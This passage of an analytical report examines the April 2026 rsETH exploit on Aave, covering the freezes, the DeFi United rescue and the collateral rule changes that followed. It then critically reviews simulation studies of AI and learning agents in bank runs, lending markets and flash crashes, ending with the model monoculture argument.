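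Depositors who could not withdraw WETH could still use it as collateral, borrow dollar tokens and leave with those. This would have spread the run to the dollar pools, so Aave's guardians, a group with the power to freeze markets, blocked new loans against WETH. The freeze protected lenders of dollar tokens but took away a source of cash from depositors who were already stuck.

OAK Research describes several effects outside Aave. The prices of stETH, a token for locked-up ether, and sUSDe, a dollar token that earns income, fell below their usual values as borrowers hurried to close their positions. Lido, which issues stETH, stopped deposits and withdrawals for everyone in its EarnETH fund, although only about 9% of the fund depended on rsETH. More than 25 projects that used the same bridge technology, including some with no rsETH, paused their bridges.

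These effects spread through different links. WETH depositors were exposed to rsETH borrowers because they shared a pool. stETH fell because borrowers sold it to reduce their debts, and the bridge pauses were a precaution in case other projects had the same weakness.

### Decisions in the first three days

The first freeze came after 77 minutes, according to Aave's *rsETH incident* (2026), the forum thread where the guardians announced it. The thief had already borrowed the money by then.

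| Time since the theft | What happened |
|---|---|
| 46 minutes | KelpDAO paused its contracts, after which a second theft of 40,000 rsETH failed |
| 1 hour 17 minutes | Aave's guardians began to freeze rsETH in all markets |
| About 2 hours | The WETH pool ran out of cash |
| About 9 hours | The guardians froze WETH in six markets |
| About 21 hours | Risk managers cut borrowing rates on four networks |
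| About 35 hours | They cut the rate on Ethereum |
| Two to three days | The Security Council of the Arbitrum blockchain froze about 30,766 ETH of the thief's money |
| About three days | Aave allowed new WETH deposits on Ethereum again |

The times for the empty pool and the WETH freeze come from Glassnode's *Anatomy of a Liquidity Freeze*. Aave's incident report dates the WETH freeze a day later, to 20 April, but the announcement of the freeze appears above a forum post that Pablo made at 11:35 on the 19th, so Glassnode's date is almost certainly right.

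The guardians acted within about half an hour of the pool emptying, but they were too late to stop the loan, and freezing rsETH did not stop withdrawals of WETH.

Forum users suggested limiting how much anyone can borrow in a given period. With a limit of $10 million an hour on loans against rsETH, for example, the thief could have taken about $13 million before the first freeze instead of $193 million. Honest borrowers who wanted a large loan would also have had to wait.

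Arbitrum's intervention went furthest. Its 12-member council used a previously unused power to move the ether out of the thief's account without the thief's signature. This saved about $71 million, but it also showed users that the council could take their money.

### One pool or many markets

Several users compared Aave with Morpho, whose separate markets do not share losses. One user wrote in the forum that Morpho had almost no exposure to rsETH because of this separation.

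Another pointed out that Morpho's own market for lending WETH against rsETH had also run out of cash, and may have been too small to interest the thief. This is a good objection, because the thief wanted a very large loan and only a pool as big as Aave's could provide one. A low limit on rsETH deposits would have protected Aave in much the same way. According to one angry user, Aave accepted up to 530,000 rsETH, which would have been 84% of all the rsETH on Ethereum.

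Fear also spread to Morpho, even though it keeps its lending markets separate. OAK Research estimated that about $1.2 billion left Morpho in the same days, while Spark, a rival lender, gained about $825 million.

Separation also has a drawback in ordinary times, because idle cash in one market cannot be used to pay depositors in another. Suppose a single pool has lent 80% of its 1,000 in deposits. It has 200 in cash and can pay a depositor who wants to withdraw 50. If the pool is split into ten markets of 100, each also 80% lent, each market has only 20 in cash, which is too little for that withdrawal. For every market to be able to pay out 50, each could lend only half its deposits.

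| | One pool of 1,000 | Ten markets of 100, each able to pay out 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Total lent | 800 | 500 |
| Depositors' return if borrowers pay 4% | 3.2% | 2% |
| Loss per depositor if 10 is never repaid | 1% for everyone | 10% in one market, none in the others |

The last row involves the same choice as the dense and sparse networks of lending agents described earlier. Depositors in a pool each bear a small part of a loss from a risk they never chose, while separate markets concentrate the loss on the people who chose that risk. Vaults such as those that lent to Stream partly undo this separation, because a curator puts one depositor's money into many markets.

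Aave itself was partly separated, because it ran a different pool on each blockchain. If only the copies had lost value, this separation would have protected depositors on Ethereum completely and cost depositors on Mantle more than 70% of their WETH. The Mantle depositors had not chosen rsETH either, but their small pool had accepted a lot of it.

Aave's newer version, V4, is a compromise between separate markets and a shared pool. Each market has its own rules and borrows from the pool up to a fixed limit, so a bad token can cost the pool no more than its market's limit. V4 did not pass $100 million in deposits until May 2026, so the April run barely tested it.

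### Who filled the gap

Aave, KelpDAO and other crypto firms organised a joint rescue called DeFi United. They needed about 163,200 ETH to back all the copies of rsETH again. KelpDAO had saved about 43,000 and Arbitrum had frozen 30,700, which left a gap of roughly 89,500 ETH, or $207 million at the prices in Aave's incident report.

By 24 April, public pledges came to 43,500 ETH, according to Whale Alert's *Aave DAO asked to commit 25,000 ETH to coordinated rsETH recovery* (2026). Up to 30,000 ETH of this was a proposed loan from Mantle to Aave, with a term of up to three years and secured partly on 5% of Aave's revenue. Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, and EtherFi, which issues a token similar to rsETH, each pledged 5,000 ETH. Aave's token holders were asked to commit another 25,000 ETH from its treasury, close to a third of the $181 million it held.

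Mantle had a strong reason to join the kind of rescue that Rogers and Veraart describe, since depositors there faced the worst losses. It could also see the danger, because the loans were public and the risk managers had published an estimate for each network.

The rescuers also needed the thief's collateral, because they would not have to back any copies of rsETH that they recovered and cancelled. One user calculated that if all holders shared the loss, cancelling the 36,167 copies pledged on Arbitrum would reduce it from 15.1% to 10.8% per token. But the loans still had health factors above 1, so the program would not release the collateral to anyone.

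Aave's token holders had to override the oracle so that the rescuers could liquidate the thief's positions. They voted to change the price of rsETH temporarily and then restore it, according to The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions*.

Much of the money for the rescue arrived slowly. According to the text of the treasury vote (Goverland, 2026), only the tokens KelpDAO had saved were available at once, and the rest could take several weeks. Index.vn's *Aave stabilizes liquidity after the rsETH exploit* reports that Arbitrum's token holders approved the release of the frozen ether, but that a US court restrained part of it because of unrelated claims against North Korea, whose hackers are the main suspects in the exploit.

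Aave Labs, the company that develops Aave, reported in its *AL Development Update* (2026) that WETH depositors could withdraw normally again by the end of May. The rescuers were still refilling the bridge's reserve, and rsETH remained frozen. The update mentions no loss for depositors.

Glassnode called the episode a liquidity freeze rather than a failure of collateral. That fits the experience of most WETH depositors, who had to wait but seem to have got their money back. But it understates the problem with the loans, whose collateral would have been at least $123.7 million short without the outside money.

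### What Aave changed

Aave's token holders have since adopted two sets of rules for accepting collateral, according to Aave's *[ARFC] Governance Framework v2*. The first, the Aave risk framework, requires reviewers to examine a token's bridges on every blockchain as strictly as the token itself. A token is ineligible if it has serious unresolved audit findings or a past theft without a documented repair. The second, Aave's *[ARFC] Technical Asset Listing Framework*, adds continuing checks after a token is accepted.

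ForkLog reports that reviewers will also count how many times one token wraps another. Aave's team also proposed an automatic control that would cut a token's loan limit to zero as soon as a measure of risk crossed a set level. If such a control had tracked whether the bridge's reserve still matched the copies, it could have blocked the thief's loans within minutes of the theft.

In November 2026, the risk firm LlamaRisk proposed going further by freezing tokens, including rsETH, that make up $1.33 billion of the collateral in Aave's main Ethereum market, according to Basis Desk's *Aave V3 Core Proposes Freezing $1.33B in Long-Tail Collateral* (2026). Borrowers owed $1.03 billion against these tokens. The plan would move riskier collateral to V4, where the limits on each market apply.

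Issuers of the affected tokens have an obvious reason to resist the plan. Rocket Pool asked for a separate review of its token, rETH, which backed $35.4 million of loans, according to EconoTimes' *Rocket Pool Seeks a Separate Aave Risk Review for rETH Token* (2026). In mid-November the plan was still a proposal.

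## Experiments: AI investors deciding whether to withdraw

To study how AI agents behave in a run like the one on Aave, researchers have simulated small runs. In three studies from 2026, language models decide whether to withdraw from a fund, a bank or a borrower before others do. One also tests agents that learn by trial and error.

### A fund with 30 investors who can leave

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulates a mutual fund with 50 investors who each own one share. Twenty never withdraw. The other 30 each decide once, without communicating, whether to withdraw.

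An investor who withdraws receives 1. To raise that money the fund has to sell 1.25 of assets, because it sells at a discount, and the cost falls on those who stay. If W investors withdraw, each of the others receives

(50 − 1.25 × W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the fund's investments do. An investor who stays therefore receives:

| Strength of the investments (θ) | If nobody else withdraws | If 20 others withdraw | If all 29 others withdraw |
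|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.33 | 1.05 |

Whatever the others do, an investor does better by withdrawing when θ is 0.45 and by staying when it is 0.80. At 0.60, staying is better only if fewer than 20 others leave. In theory, everyone should withdraw when θ is below 0.5 and stay when it is above about 0.76 (Anand and colleagues give 0.77). Between those values, either everybody stays or everybody leaves, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model of bank runs.

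A second version of the game adds the risk of default. The fund's investments return 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, so when θ is 0.80 the fund fails one time in five. The average payoff is the same as in the first version, so an investor who cares only about the average should make the same choice in both.

### What the two kinds of agent did

The Q-learning agents started without knowing the payoff formula. At each level of θ, an agent updates its estimated payoff for whichever action it has just taken, staying or withdrawing:

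new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × payoff just received

Anand and colleagues trained a group of 30 agents 25 times. Each agent usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes picks at random to test the other. These random choices become rarer during training, which lasted 500,000 rounds.

For the language-model investors, they used DeepSeek's R1-0528, a reasoning model from May 2025. The prompt gave the formula and all the numbers, and the model had no practice rounds. Each investor was a separate request with the same prompt, at the setting that minimises randomness. The two kinds of agent behaved as follows:

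| | Weak fund (θ below 0.5) | Middling (0.5 to 0.77) | Strong (above 0.77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | All withdraw | All withdraw or all stay | All stay |
| Q-learning, no default risk | All withdraw | All withdraw below 0.56, all stay above | All stay |
| Q-learning, default risk | All withdraw | Nearly all withdraw | Nearly all withdraw up to about 0.85 |
| Language model, no default risk | All withdraw | Some withdraw, fewer as θ rises | All stay |
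| Language model, default risk | All withdraw | Almost the same as without it | All stay |

The Q-learners switched at 0.56, the point where staying would pay exactly 1 on average if every other investor decided by tossing a coin. They gave up a little money by leaving at values between 0.5 and 0.56. At 0.55, for example, each would have received 1.10 if all had stayed.

Anand and colleagues also tested each kind of agent with no default risk and no other investor able to withdraw. Both kinds switched at about 0.5, as they should. Their results therefore differ in the middle range because the agents have to allow for what others will do.

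### How defaults taught agents to leave a sound fund

With default risk, the Q-learners kept withdrawing from funds that could have survived even if all 30 had left. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the *hot stove effect*, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either.

In a fund with θ at 0.80 where everyone stays, staying pays 2 four times out of five and nothing otherwise, so an agent's estimate of the payoff from staying hovers around 1.6, well above the 1 it gets for withdrawing. Each default reduces the estimate by 10%, so five defaults in a row bring it down from 1.6 to 0.94, and the agent starts to withdraw.

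The chance of five defaults in a row is about 1 in 3,000. But if the 25 levels of θ in the experiment get equal shares of the 500,000 training rounds, each level comes up 20,000 times, so such a streak will probably happen several times.

Once an agent has switched to withdrawing, it can correct its estimate of what staying earns only when it chooses at random, which happens in fewer than 1% of rounds by the end of training. A default also hits every agent that stayed, so their estimates fall together. Once the others have withdrawn, an agent that tries staying earns only 1.05 on average, barely more than it would by withdrawing.

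At 0.95, an agent would need to see about seven defaults in a row before it switched to withdrawing, which has a chance of less than one in a billion. This fits the finding that excess withdrawals stopped at about 0.85. Anand and colleagues think that with longer training, excess withdrawals would eventually spread to every fund with any risk of default.

Three variations support the explanation:

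- When a default left investors with 0.75 instead of nothing, and the average return stayed the same, the switching point fell by about 0.2. An agent at 0.80 would then need 12 defaults in a row to start withdrawing.
- Agents that gave less weight to each new payoff took longer to start withdrawing, and the slowest learners had hardly begun by the end of training.
- When all the investors could leave and the fund could run out of cash, the switching point rose to about 0.95, although withdrawing had become risky too.

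More random testing would also reduce the problem, but Anand and colleagues consider endless testing unrealistic because it costs money. Their objection holds for testing with real money, but less so for training in a simulator.

A more important objection is that these agents learn only from the option they choose. Real funds publish their returns, so a program that withdrew could still see what it would have earned by staying. The hot stove effect is more plausible for private loans, where often only the lenders learn how the borrower performed.

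### Why copies of the same language model disagreed

Default risk made little difference to the language models because they calculated average payoffs instead of learning from bad luck. In the middle range, though, 30 copies of one model with identical prompts made different decisions from one another.

To find out why, Anand and colleagues had another language model read the investors' written reasoning and sort it by what each expected the others to do. When θ was 0.55, investors who expected the others to stay also stayed. The rest withdrew. Some expected a rush to leave, some assumed the others were equally likely to stay or go, and some looked only at the worst case.

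The investors agreed on the arithmetic. At 0.55, staying stops being worthwhile once 13.3 others withdraw, and the investors' calculations averaged 13.6. Anand and colleagues think that tiny numerical differences between requests switched the model from one line of reasoning to another. This is plausible, but a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable record of what produced its answer.

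The investors became more consistent when each received a private estimate of θ, with a random error of up to 0.05, instead of the true value. Each then withdrew if its estimate fell below a certain threshold, and assumed that the others would do the same. In theory, the threshold is about 0.57.

Private signals lead language models to follow the same rule, but not always to take the same action. In one round at 0.55, 16 withdrew and 14 stayed because their estimates fell on both sides of the threshold. The theoretical formula gives an average of 21 or 22 withdrawals, so that round matched it only loosely. In a summary for the ECB, Anand and colleagues write that private signals lead the models to take the same action, but "follow the same rule" would be more accurate.

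The model may also have been recalling textbook theory. Anand and colleagues argue that it was not, because a remembered solution would have produced the same answer each time. But textbook theory allows two outcomes in the middle range, so a model that knew the theory well could still give either. When the investors received private estimates, some explicitly recognised the problem as a *global game*, economists' name for this kind of economic model.

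Anand and colleagues tried two other prompts. One removed all mention of a fund and called the choices A and B, and fewer agents withdrew in the middle range. The researchers suspect financial language makes the model more cautious. The other prompt described the fund in words and dollar amounts instead of a formula, and the results barely changed.

The model therefore did not need the formula to do the calculation. But both prompts described the same game with complete information, so neither test rules out recall. Real investors rarely know how many others can leave or exactly what each withdrawal costs.

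### Seven newer models in FRAIL

In *Ex Machina*, the language models decide once and never see anyone else withdraw. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) describes FRAIL, a simulation in which agents decide repeatedly and see how earlier decisions have affected the bank, borrower or project.

The experiments tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.3 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiniMax M3. Each model played each of three settings five times, with copies of itself in every role.

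| Setting | Choice | Failures in 35 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 15 depositors stay or withdraw, for up to 12 rounds | 27 |
| Debt rollover | 8 lenders extend their loans or demand repayment, for up to 7 rounds | 29 |
| Crowdfunding | 15 backers pledge or wait, and the project needs 14 pledges within 9 rounds | 8 |

The bank has total deposits of 15. It has little cash, and its other assets fetch only 85% of their face value if it sells them early. Once the cash is gone, each unit withdrawn forces it to sell assets that would have been worth 1.33 at maturity, but cancels a debt of only 1.11. It fails when withdrawals exceed about 8.5.

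A depositor who stays earns 11.4% if the bank survives, but gets back only about 84% of their money if it fails just past the limit. Staying therefore pays more on average than withdrawing unless the chance of failure exceeds roughly 40%. The right choice depends on what the other depositors do, as it does for the fund in the middle range of *Ex Machina*.

The borrower in the debt-rollover setting is even more fragile. Its first assets do not mature until round 4, and it can sell them early only at 70% of face value. By Fu and colleagues' figures, it becomes insolvent immediately if both lenders whose loans are due in round 1 demand repayment, because its remaining assets would be worth 6.87 at maturity, less than its debts of 6.89. Of the 29 failures, 26 happened before the first assets matured.

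Crowdfunding failed less often because waiting does no immediate harm, and backers get their money back if the project never starts.

No model reliably prevented failure in both settings. With DeepSeek's agents, the bank survived all five trials, but the borrower failed in all five. With either GPT model, every trial in both settings ended in failure. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that, with only five trials per setting, a model that failed all five could still have a true success rate of up to 43%.

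The experiment's design probably contributed to some of the bank runs. Each depositor reported a probability of withdrawing rather than choosing an action, and the software drew the action at random in every round. If each depositor reported just 7%, about 58% of them would have withdrawn by the end of 12 rounds, enough to make the bank fail. The prompt also did not tell depositors how many rounds there would be, so they could not account for this cumulative effect.

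Random withdrawals by agents that reported being more likely to stay may have started some of the runs. They can't explain everything, because the average reported probability of withdrawing rose towards 53% as the bank weakened. Fu and colleagues mention a version in which agents choose directly as a possible further test.

### Commitments that stopped the runs

Fu and colleagues then let agents make commitments, which the software enforced, in one of three ways:

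- **Paid commitments.** The bank offers depositors extra money to stay for a fixed time, payable only if it survives.
- **Unpaid agreements.** The bank asks depositors to promise to stay. They can leave after giving one round's notice.
- **Coalitions.** Depositors form their own group, see how much its members have committed, and have to give notice before leaving.

Borrowers and project founders could make similar offers to their lenders and backers, who could also form coalitions. All three kinds of commitment reduced the number of failures:

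| Failures in 35 runs | No commitments | Paid | Unpaid | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 27 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Debt rollover | 29 | 17 | 13 | 15 |
| Crowdfunding | 8 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Paying for commitments worked less well in the first two settings because the promised payments became debts of the bank or borrower, which then made fewer offers, so fewer agents committed. In crowdfunding, paid commitments launched the most projects, though later than the other two kinds did. Fu and colleagues' conclusion that paid commitments are never the best option is therefore true only for their measure of total welfare.

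Fu and colleagues also argue that early commitments work by giving everyone else confidence. Some of the effect, however, follows directly from the bank's failure threshold. The bank fails only if withdrawals exceed about 8.5 of its 15 in deposits, so once 6.5 are locked in, the remaining depositors cannot make it fail by withdrawing. Coalitions locked in 11.9 on average, well above the 6.5 needed.

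Some evidence suggests that coalitions also made depositors more confident. With coalitions, depositors who had not committed reported about a 20% chance of withdrawing, far below the level depositors reached without any commitments. But agents in these runs also received more up-to-date information, and Fu and colleagues did not test its effect separately.

Commitments did not help every model. GPT-5.6 Terra still failed all five bank runs with coalitions. The results support giving agents a way to commit, but not relying on them to use it.

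### News of one bank's failure reaching another's depositors

Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, studied how a run spreads between banks. They used language models as stand-ins for human depositors, so their study provides less direct evidence about AI agents than the other two do.

One simulation models the US banking crisis of March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed after a one-day run. First Republic, another bank with many large uninsured deposits, failed on 1 May. The simulation includes these two banks and a safer regional bank, each with 50 depositors. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini makes the depositors' decisions.

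Each round, a depositor sees the bank's finances, the share of depositors who withdrew in the previous one, and messages from contacts. The depositor then withdraws or stays, and can post a message. A few links between depositors of different banks carry news from one bank to another. When a bank fails, its depositors post about it.

In the main run, SVB failed after depositors withdrew 30% of its deposits, and First Republic failed after they withdrew 40%. The regional bank lost 6% of its deposits and survived. Rajan and Ruaño also report withdrawal rates of 81.3% for uninsured depositors and 34.5% for insured ones. Both rates are higher than the average for the three banks, so they may include requests that the banks did not process.

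Rajan and Ruaño then switched the channels between banks on and off, with 20 runs for each combination:

| Channels switched on | Runs in which First Republic failed |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| General news of SVB's trouble | 1 |
| Contacts among a bank's own depositors | 1 |
| Links between the two banks' depositors | 4 |
| Links and contacts | 13 |
| All three | 17 |

Links between the banks brought alarm into First Republic, and contacts within the bank spread it, so the two channels together did far more damage than either alone. This is the most useful result because a supervisor who tested each channel separately would have missed most of the risk.

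The paper also claims a tipping point that the table contradicts. It says First Republic survives most runs when the strength of general news is below about 0.10 and fails most above that level, but the bank failed in 13 of 20 runs with the news switched off.

Much of the contagion was built into the experiment. Rajan and Ruaño scripted some of SVB's decline, and the software counted First Republic as failed once withdrawals passed 35%. The bank's published risk of default rose automatically as depositors withdrew. The depositors' prompt also described them as more likely to withdraw if their contacts were worried or many others had just withdrawn.

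When Rajan and Ruaño replaced the language model with a fixed formula, they found much the same pattern. This makes their findings about networks more credible, but it also means the findings depend little on how language models behave.

The FRAIL bank has the same ratios of cash and assets to deposits, the same returns and the same early-sale price that Rajan and Ruaño calculated for SVB, so its failure rate of 77% applies to an unusually fragile bank. But when Fu and colleagues made the bank slightly stronger, with more cash and higher returns, it still survived only 3 of 20 runs without commitments.

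### From small experiments to markets

The investors in these experiments are few and roughly equal in size, but real runs can depend on a handful of large depositors, as Rajan and Ruaño note from payments data for March 2023. In such a run, one large AI agent's decision could matter more than the average behaviour of thousands of small ones.

With many small investors, the language models' disagreement might be less of a problem than it seems in *Ex Machina*. If 30 agents each have an independent 50% chance of withdrawing, the share that leaves typically varies by about 9 percentage points between rounds. With 3,000 agents it varies by less than 1 point, which a fund could plan for. The fund could not rely on this if something made the agents change their minds together, as a shared model or interface might.

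The prompts in all three studies also differ from what an agent would see in a market. Even the comparatively neutral FRAIL prompt includes a reminder to depositors that "heavy redemptions in previous rounds may indicate elevated risk". Rewording the prompt was enough to change withdrawals in *Ex Machina*, so the exact failure rates are unlikely to carry over to markets.

The choice of model matters at least as much. *Ex Machina* tested only one language model, and its results might not hold for others, since FRAIL found large differences between models. A model trained on text about SVB's 2023 failure might also recognise the story if the prompt named the banks.

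In all three studies, the agents in each run were all copies of a single model. Anand and colleagues suggest mixing different kinds of agent as a next step. Fu and colleagues say their results are not forecasts of real crises, and Rajan and Ruaño call their model a proof of concept.

The experiments also provide little evidence about how quickly crises unfold. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses a theoretical model to show that AI makes crises faster and more severe, partly because AI systems process information quickly and use the same data. Testing this would require agents that can act at any moment. In Rajan and Ruaño's simulation, each round represents about four hours and a bank pays out at most 10% of its deposits per round, whereas Aave's WETH pool on Ethereum ran out of cash within about two hours of the theft.

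## Experiments: AI borrowers and traders that share a model or an interface

Language models sometimes choose an option because of its place in a list. *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (Li, 2026) tested whether this tendency could change how much debt a whole market takes on.

Each simulated market has 15 language-model borrowers and runs for 15 rounds. In each round, every borrower either borrows dollars to buy more of a token, sells tokens to repay debt, or does nothing. Five borrowers use Llama 3.1 8B, five use Qwen 2.5 7B and five use Mistral 7B, which are all small models.

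Li ran 12 matched pairs of markets. Both markets in a pair started with the same balances and received the same news. In one, every borrower saw the three options in the same order. In the other, Li spread the six possible orders among the borrowers.

### Debt follows the first option on the menu

The tokens serve as collateral. A borrower can take out a new loan only if its total debt stays at or below 70% of the value of its tokens, and the program starts a liquidation if the debt passes 80%. Both rules use the token price on a small automated exchange, which is the exchange's dollars divided by its tokens. The exchange starts with 1,000 tokens and $100,000, so the price starts at $100, and a purchase of five tokens raises it by about 1%.

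Suppose a borrower has tokens worth $1,000 and owes $400. The limit on that collateral is $700, so the borrower has $300 of unused capacity. Li added up this capacity for all 15 borrowers and used it as the unit for measuring debt:

debt growth = (final debt − initial debt) / initial unused capacity

The result can be more than 1 because tokens bought on credit become collateral for further loans. At a constant price, the borrower in the example could add $1,000 of debt, bringing its total debt to $1,400, which is 70% of its $2,000 in collateral.

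| Option listed first | Debt growth, same order for all | Debt growth, orders spread | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow more | 1.23 | 0.62 | +0.61 |
| Do nothing | 0.50 | 0.61 | −0.11 |
| Repay | 0.40 | 0.91 | −0.51 |

All four markets that listed "borrow more" first ended with more debt than their partners, and all four that listed "repay" first ended with less. The combined effect is 1.12 units. If the order made no difference, an effect this large in either direction would occur in only 2 of 8,100 equally likely ways of assigning the orders.

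About a quarter of the 1.12 comes from differences between the partner markets, which should average out to zero over many experiments. Comparing only the markets where everyone saw the same order gives a gap of 0.83 units, or about $3,800 per market.

Debt growth averaged 0.71 whether or not all the borrowers in a market shared an order, but it varied twice as much from market to market when they did.

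Li also replaced the language models with fixed-rule programs that ignored the order, and the effect disappeared. In a separate test of single decisions, moving "borrow more" from last to first raised requests to borrow by 29 percentage points with the original prompt and by 15 points with a revised one.

### How much the lending rules absorbed

To find out how much of the difference the market's rules had removed, Li replayed the borrowers' recorded requests under different rules. The gap here is between markets that listed "borrow more" first and those that listed "repay" first:

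| Rules in the replay | Gap in debt growth |
|---|---|
| Every request to borrow goes through at a price of $100 | 1.55 |
| Add the 70% limit, with tokens valued at $100 | 0.74 |
| Let trades move the price borrowers pay | 0.69 |
| Value collateral at the moving price too, as in the experiment | 0.83 |

The rules removed a little under half of the gap. About 41% of the difference in borrowing remained, compared with 93% of the difference in repayment. The 70% limit can block a loan, but nothing forces a borrower to sell collateral before a liquidation.

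The last rule widened the gap because each purchase raised the token's price, which increased the value of everybody's collateral and let others borrow more. The replay is only a rough guide, because real borrowers would have made different requests once the rules changed.

None of these markets had a liquidation or any bad debt. The experiment shows correlated borrowing, which can create the conditions for a cascade, but not a cascade itself.

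Li then calculated how a 30% fall in the token's price would have affected the final balances. Tokens worth $100 would be worth $70, and liquidators take an 8% bonus, so the collateral would cover at most 70 / 1.08 = $64.80 of debt. A $60 debt would cause no loss, while a $70 debt would leave $5.20 unpaid.

Losses start only above that threshold, so they grow faster than debt. The markets that listed "borrow more" first had 58% more debt than those that listed "repay" first, but about four times the losses ($630 versus $151 per market).

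Those figures assume that liquidation sales don't move the price. When Li let the sales lower the price that triggers further liquidations, average losses rose from $323 to $586 in the markets with a shared order and by almost the same proportion, from $282 to $507, in the partner markets. Sharing an order therefore did not make forced sales spread more strongly on average, though it left some markets with much more debt when prices fell.

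The effect may be smaller with better models. In a version of the market with price-relevant news, it was 1.33 units for the small models and 0.33 for a group of larger ones that included Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

### Selling in a simulated crash

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, studied what happens when many AI agents hold shares in the same company. They first tested three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model read descriptions of 108 situations, three times each, and had to buy, sell or hold. In each one, it owned 300 shares, either just bought or held at a 3% loss. The share price had risen or fallen by up to 6% in the past five minutes, and half the descriptions included an unconfirmed report that the company was under investigation.

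DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold in 77% of cases. Without the report, the models differed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% and its shares were already at a loss. Gemini often bought after the price fell if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

Wang and Saxena turned these answers into probabilities and gave them to hundreds of simulated agents, each of which decided once every four minutes. Other traders in the market know that the share is worth $100, and they buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price falls below that. If somebody sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price therefore has to fall about $2.50 to attract enough buyers.

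With 400 agents, the average of the deepest falls in each run was as follows:

| Shock | No agents | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False report about the company | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Sale of 120,000 shares in ten minutes | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Sale of 220,000 shares in five minutes | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

The agents started a crash after the false report, and some of them turned a moderate fall into a crash or deepened a crash that had already begun. Luna's agents ignored price changes, so they did not worsen the effect of either large sale. No crash was permanent, but that follows from the design, because the other traders always know the true value and never run out of money.

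Flash crashes, which Wang and Saxena define as falls of at least 5%, became much more common as the number of agents increased. After the false report, 100 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in 2% of runs, 200 agents in 92%, and 300 agents in every run. Two hundred agents hold only 60,000 shares, half as many as the market absorbed in the ten-minute sale. Their sales caused a larger fall because each agent sold everything in one order, and all the orders arrived within four minutes.

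The results also depended on timing and market depth. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash after the report in 13% of runs, down from 100%, but 600 agents still caused one in 97%. With twice as many buyers, the agents no longer turned the ten-minute sale into a crash.

The most severe cascade occurred when Wang and Saxena gave every agent a fixed rule to sell after a 3% loss. The price more than halved in 400 of 450 runs. Each group of sales pushed other agents past the same threshold, as in the forced sales of August 2007.

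The findings on false news are more reliable than those on price falls. Wang and Saxena had only nine answers for each market state, so for a model that rarely sells, a few different answers would change the results a lot. When they resampled the answers, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the ten-minute sale into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%. They also let Luna make live decisions after the false report. With 200 agents, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs, the same as with the stored answers.

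These agents had no debts, so they could lose money but not default. The simulation therefore covers forced and panic selling but leaves out lenders.

### More agents, and a smaller harmful share

In the crash simulation, agents affect each other only through prices. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents exchange messages as well. Some agents are harmful and spread misleading information, while the others weigh what they hear against their own information. All of them trade in a shared market for 30 days.

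The researchers say that a market has collapsed if the misleading information spreads widely and there is also either a severe price distortion or a severe shortage of buyers and sellers. They increased the share of harmful agents until half the runs ended in collapse:

| Total agents | Harmful share needed | Harmful agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | About 5 |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44 |

Across all six population sizes tested, the required share of harmful agents falls roughly in proportion to N^−0.22, where N is the total number of agents, so the required number grows roughly as N^0.78. Doubling the population cuts the required share by about 14% but raises the required number by about 71%. Someone who tested only a small population could therefore overestimate the safety of a large one by assuming that the same percentage would be needed, or underestimate it by assuming the same number.

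In this simulation, doubling the average number of contacts lowered the required share by 1.7 percentage points, while making agents follow each other more closely barely changed it.

Most agents follow fixed rules, and only a few use language models. Runs without any language models showed the same pattern, though with too few repetitions to be sure of the trend. The result is therefore mainly about networks and gives little evidence of how AI agents behave. The collapse thresholds are also specific to the simulator, so 2.2% is not an estimate for a real market.

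### The monoculture argument

A *monoculture* exists when many agents rely on the same model, data or interface, so that they make the same mistakes together. The argument that this could cause a financial cascade has four premises:

1. Many agents use the same few models.
2. Agents that share a model make similar decisions.
3. When they all trade in one direction, there are too few traders on the other side.
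4. The resulting losses spread to other agents and firms.

All four have some support, but it is uneven, and no experiment described here tests them together. Li's borrowers took on debt together but none were liquidated, while Wang and Saxena's agents crashed the market although they had no debt.

### Whether agents share models

Use of AI models is concentrated among a few providers. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, cites figures showing that one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and that three providers received 88% of business spending on AI models in 2025. These figures cover all uses of AI, so they are weak evidence about trading. The Bank of England found that specialist trading firms tend to build their own models.

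Some groups of trading agents share a model. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, report on two such groups that the AI trading lab DXRG ran on crypto markets in 2026. All 3,505 accounts in the first group used the same Qwen model. In the second, 86 of the 91 agents active on one day in July shared one model.

Counting models can also make a market look more diverse than it is. In Li's lending experiment, a third of the borrowers used each model, but those using Llama bought 86% of the tokens purchased on credit, and those using Qwen never traded.

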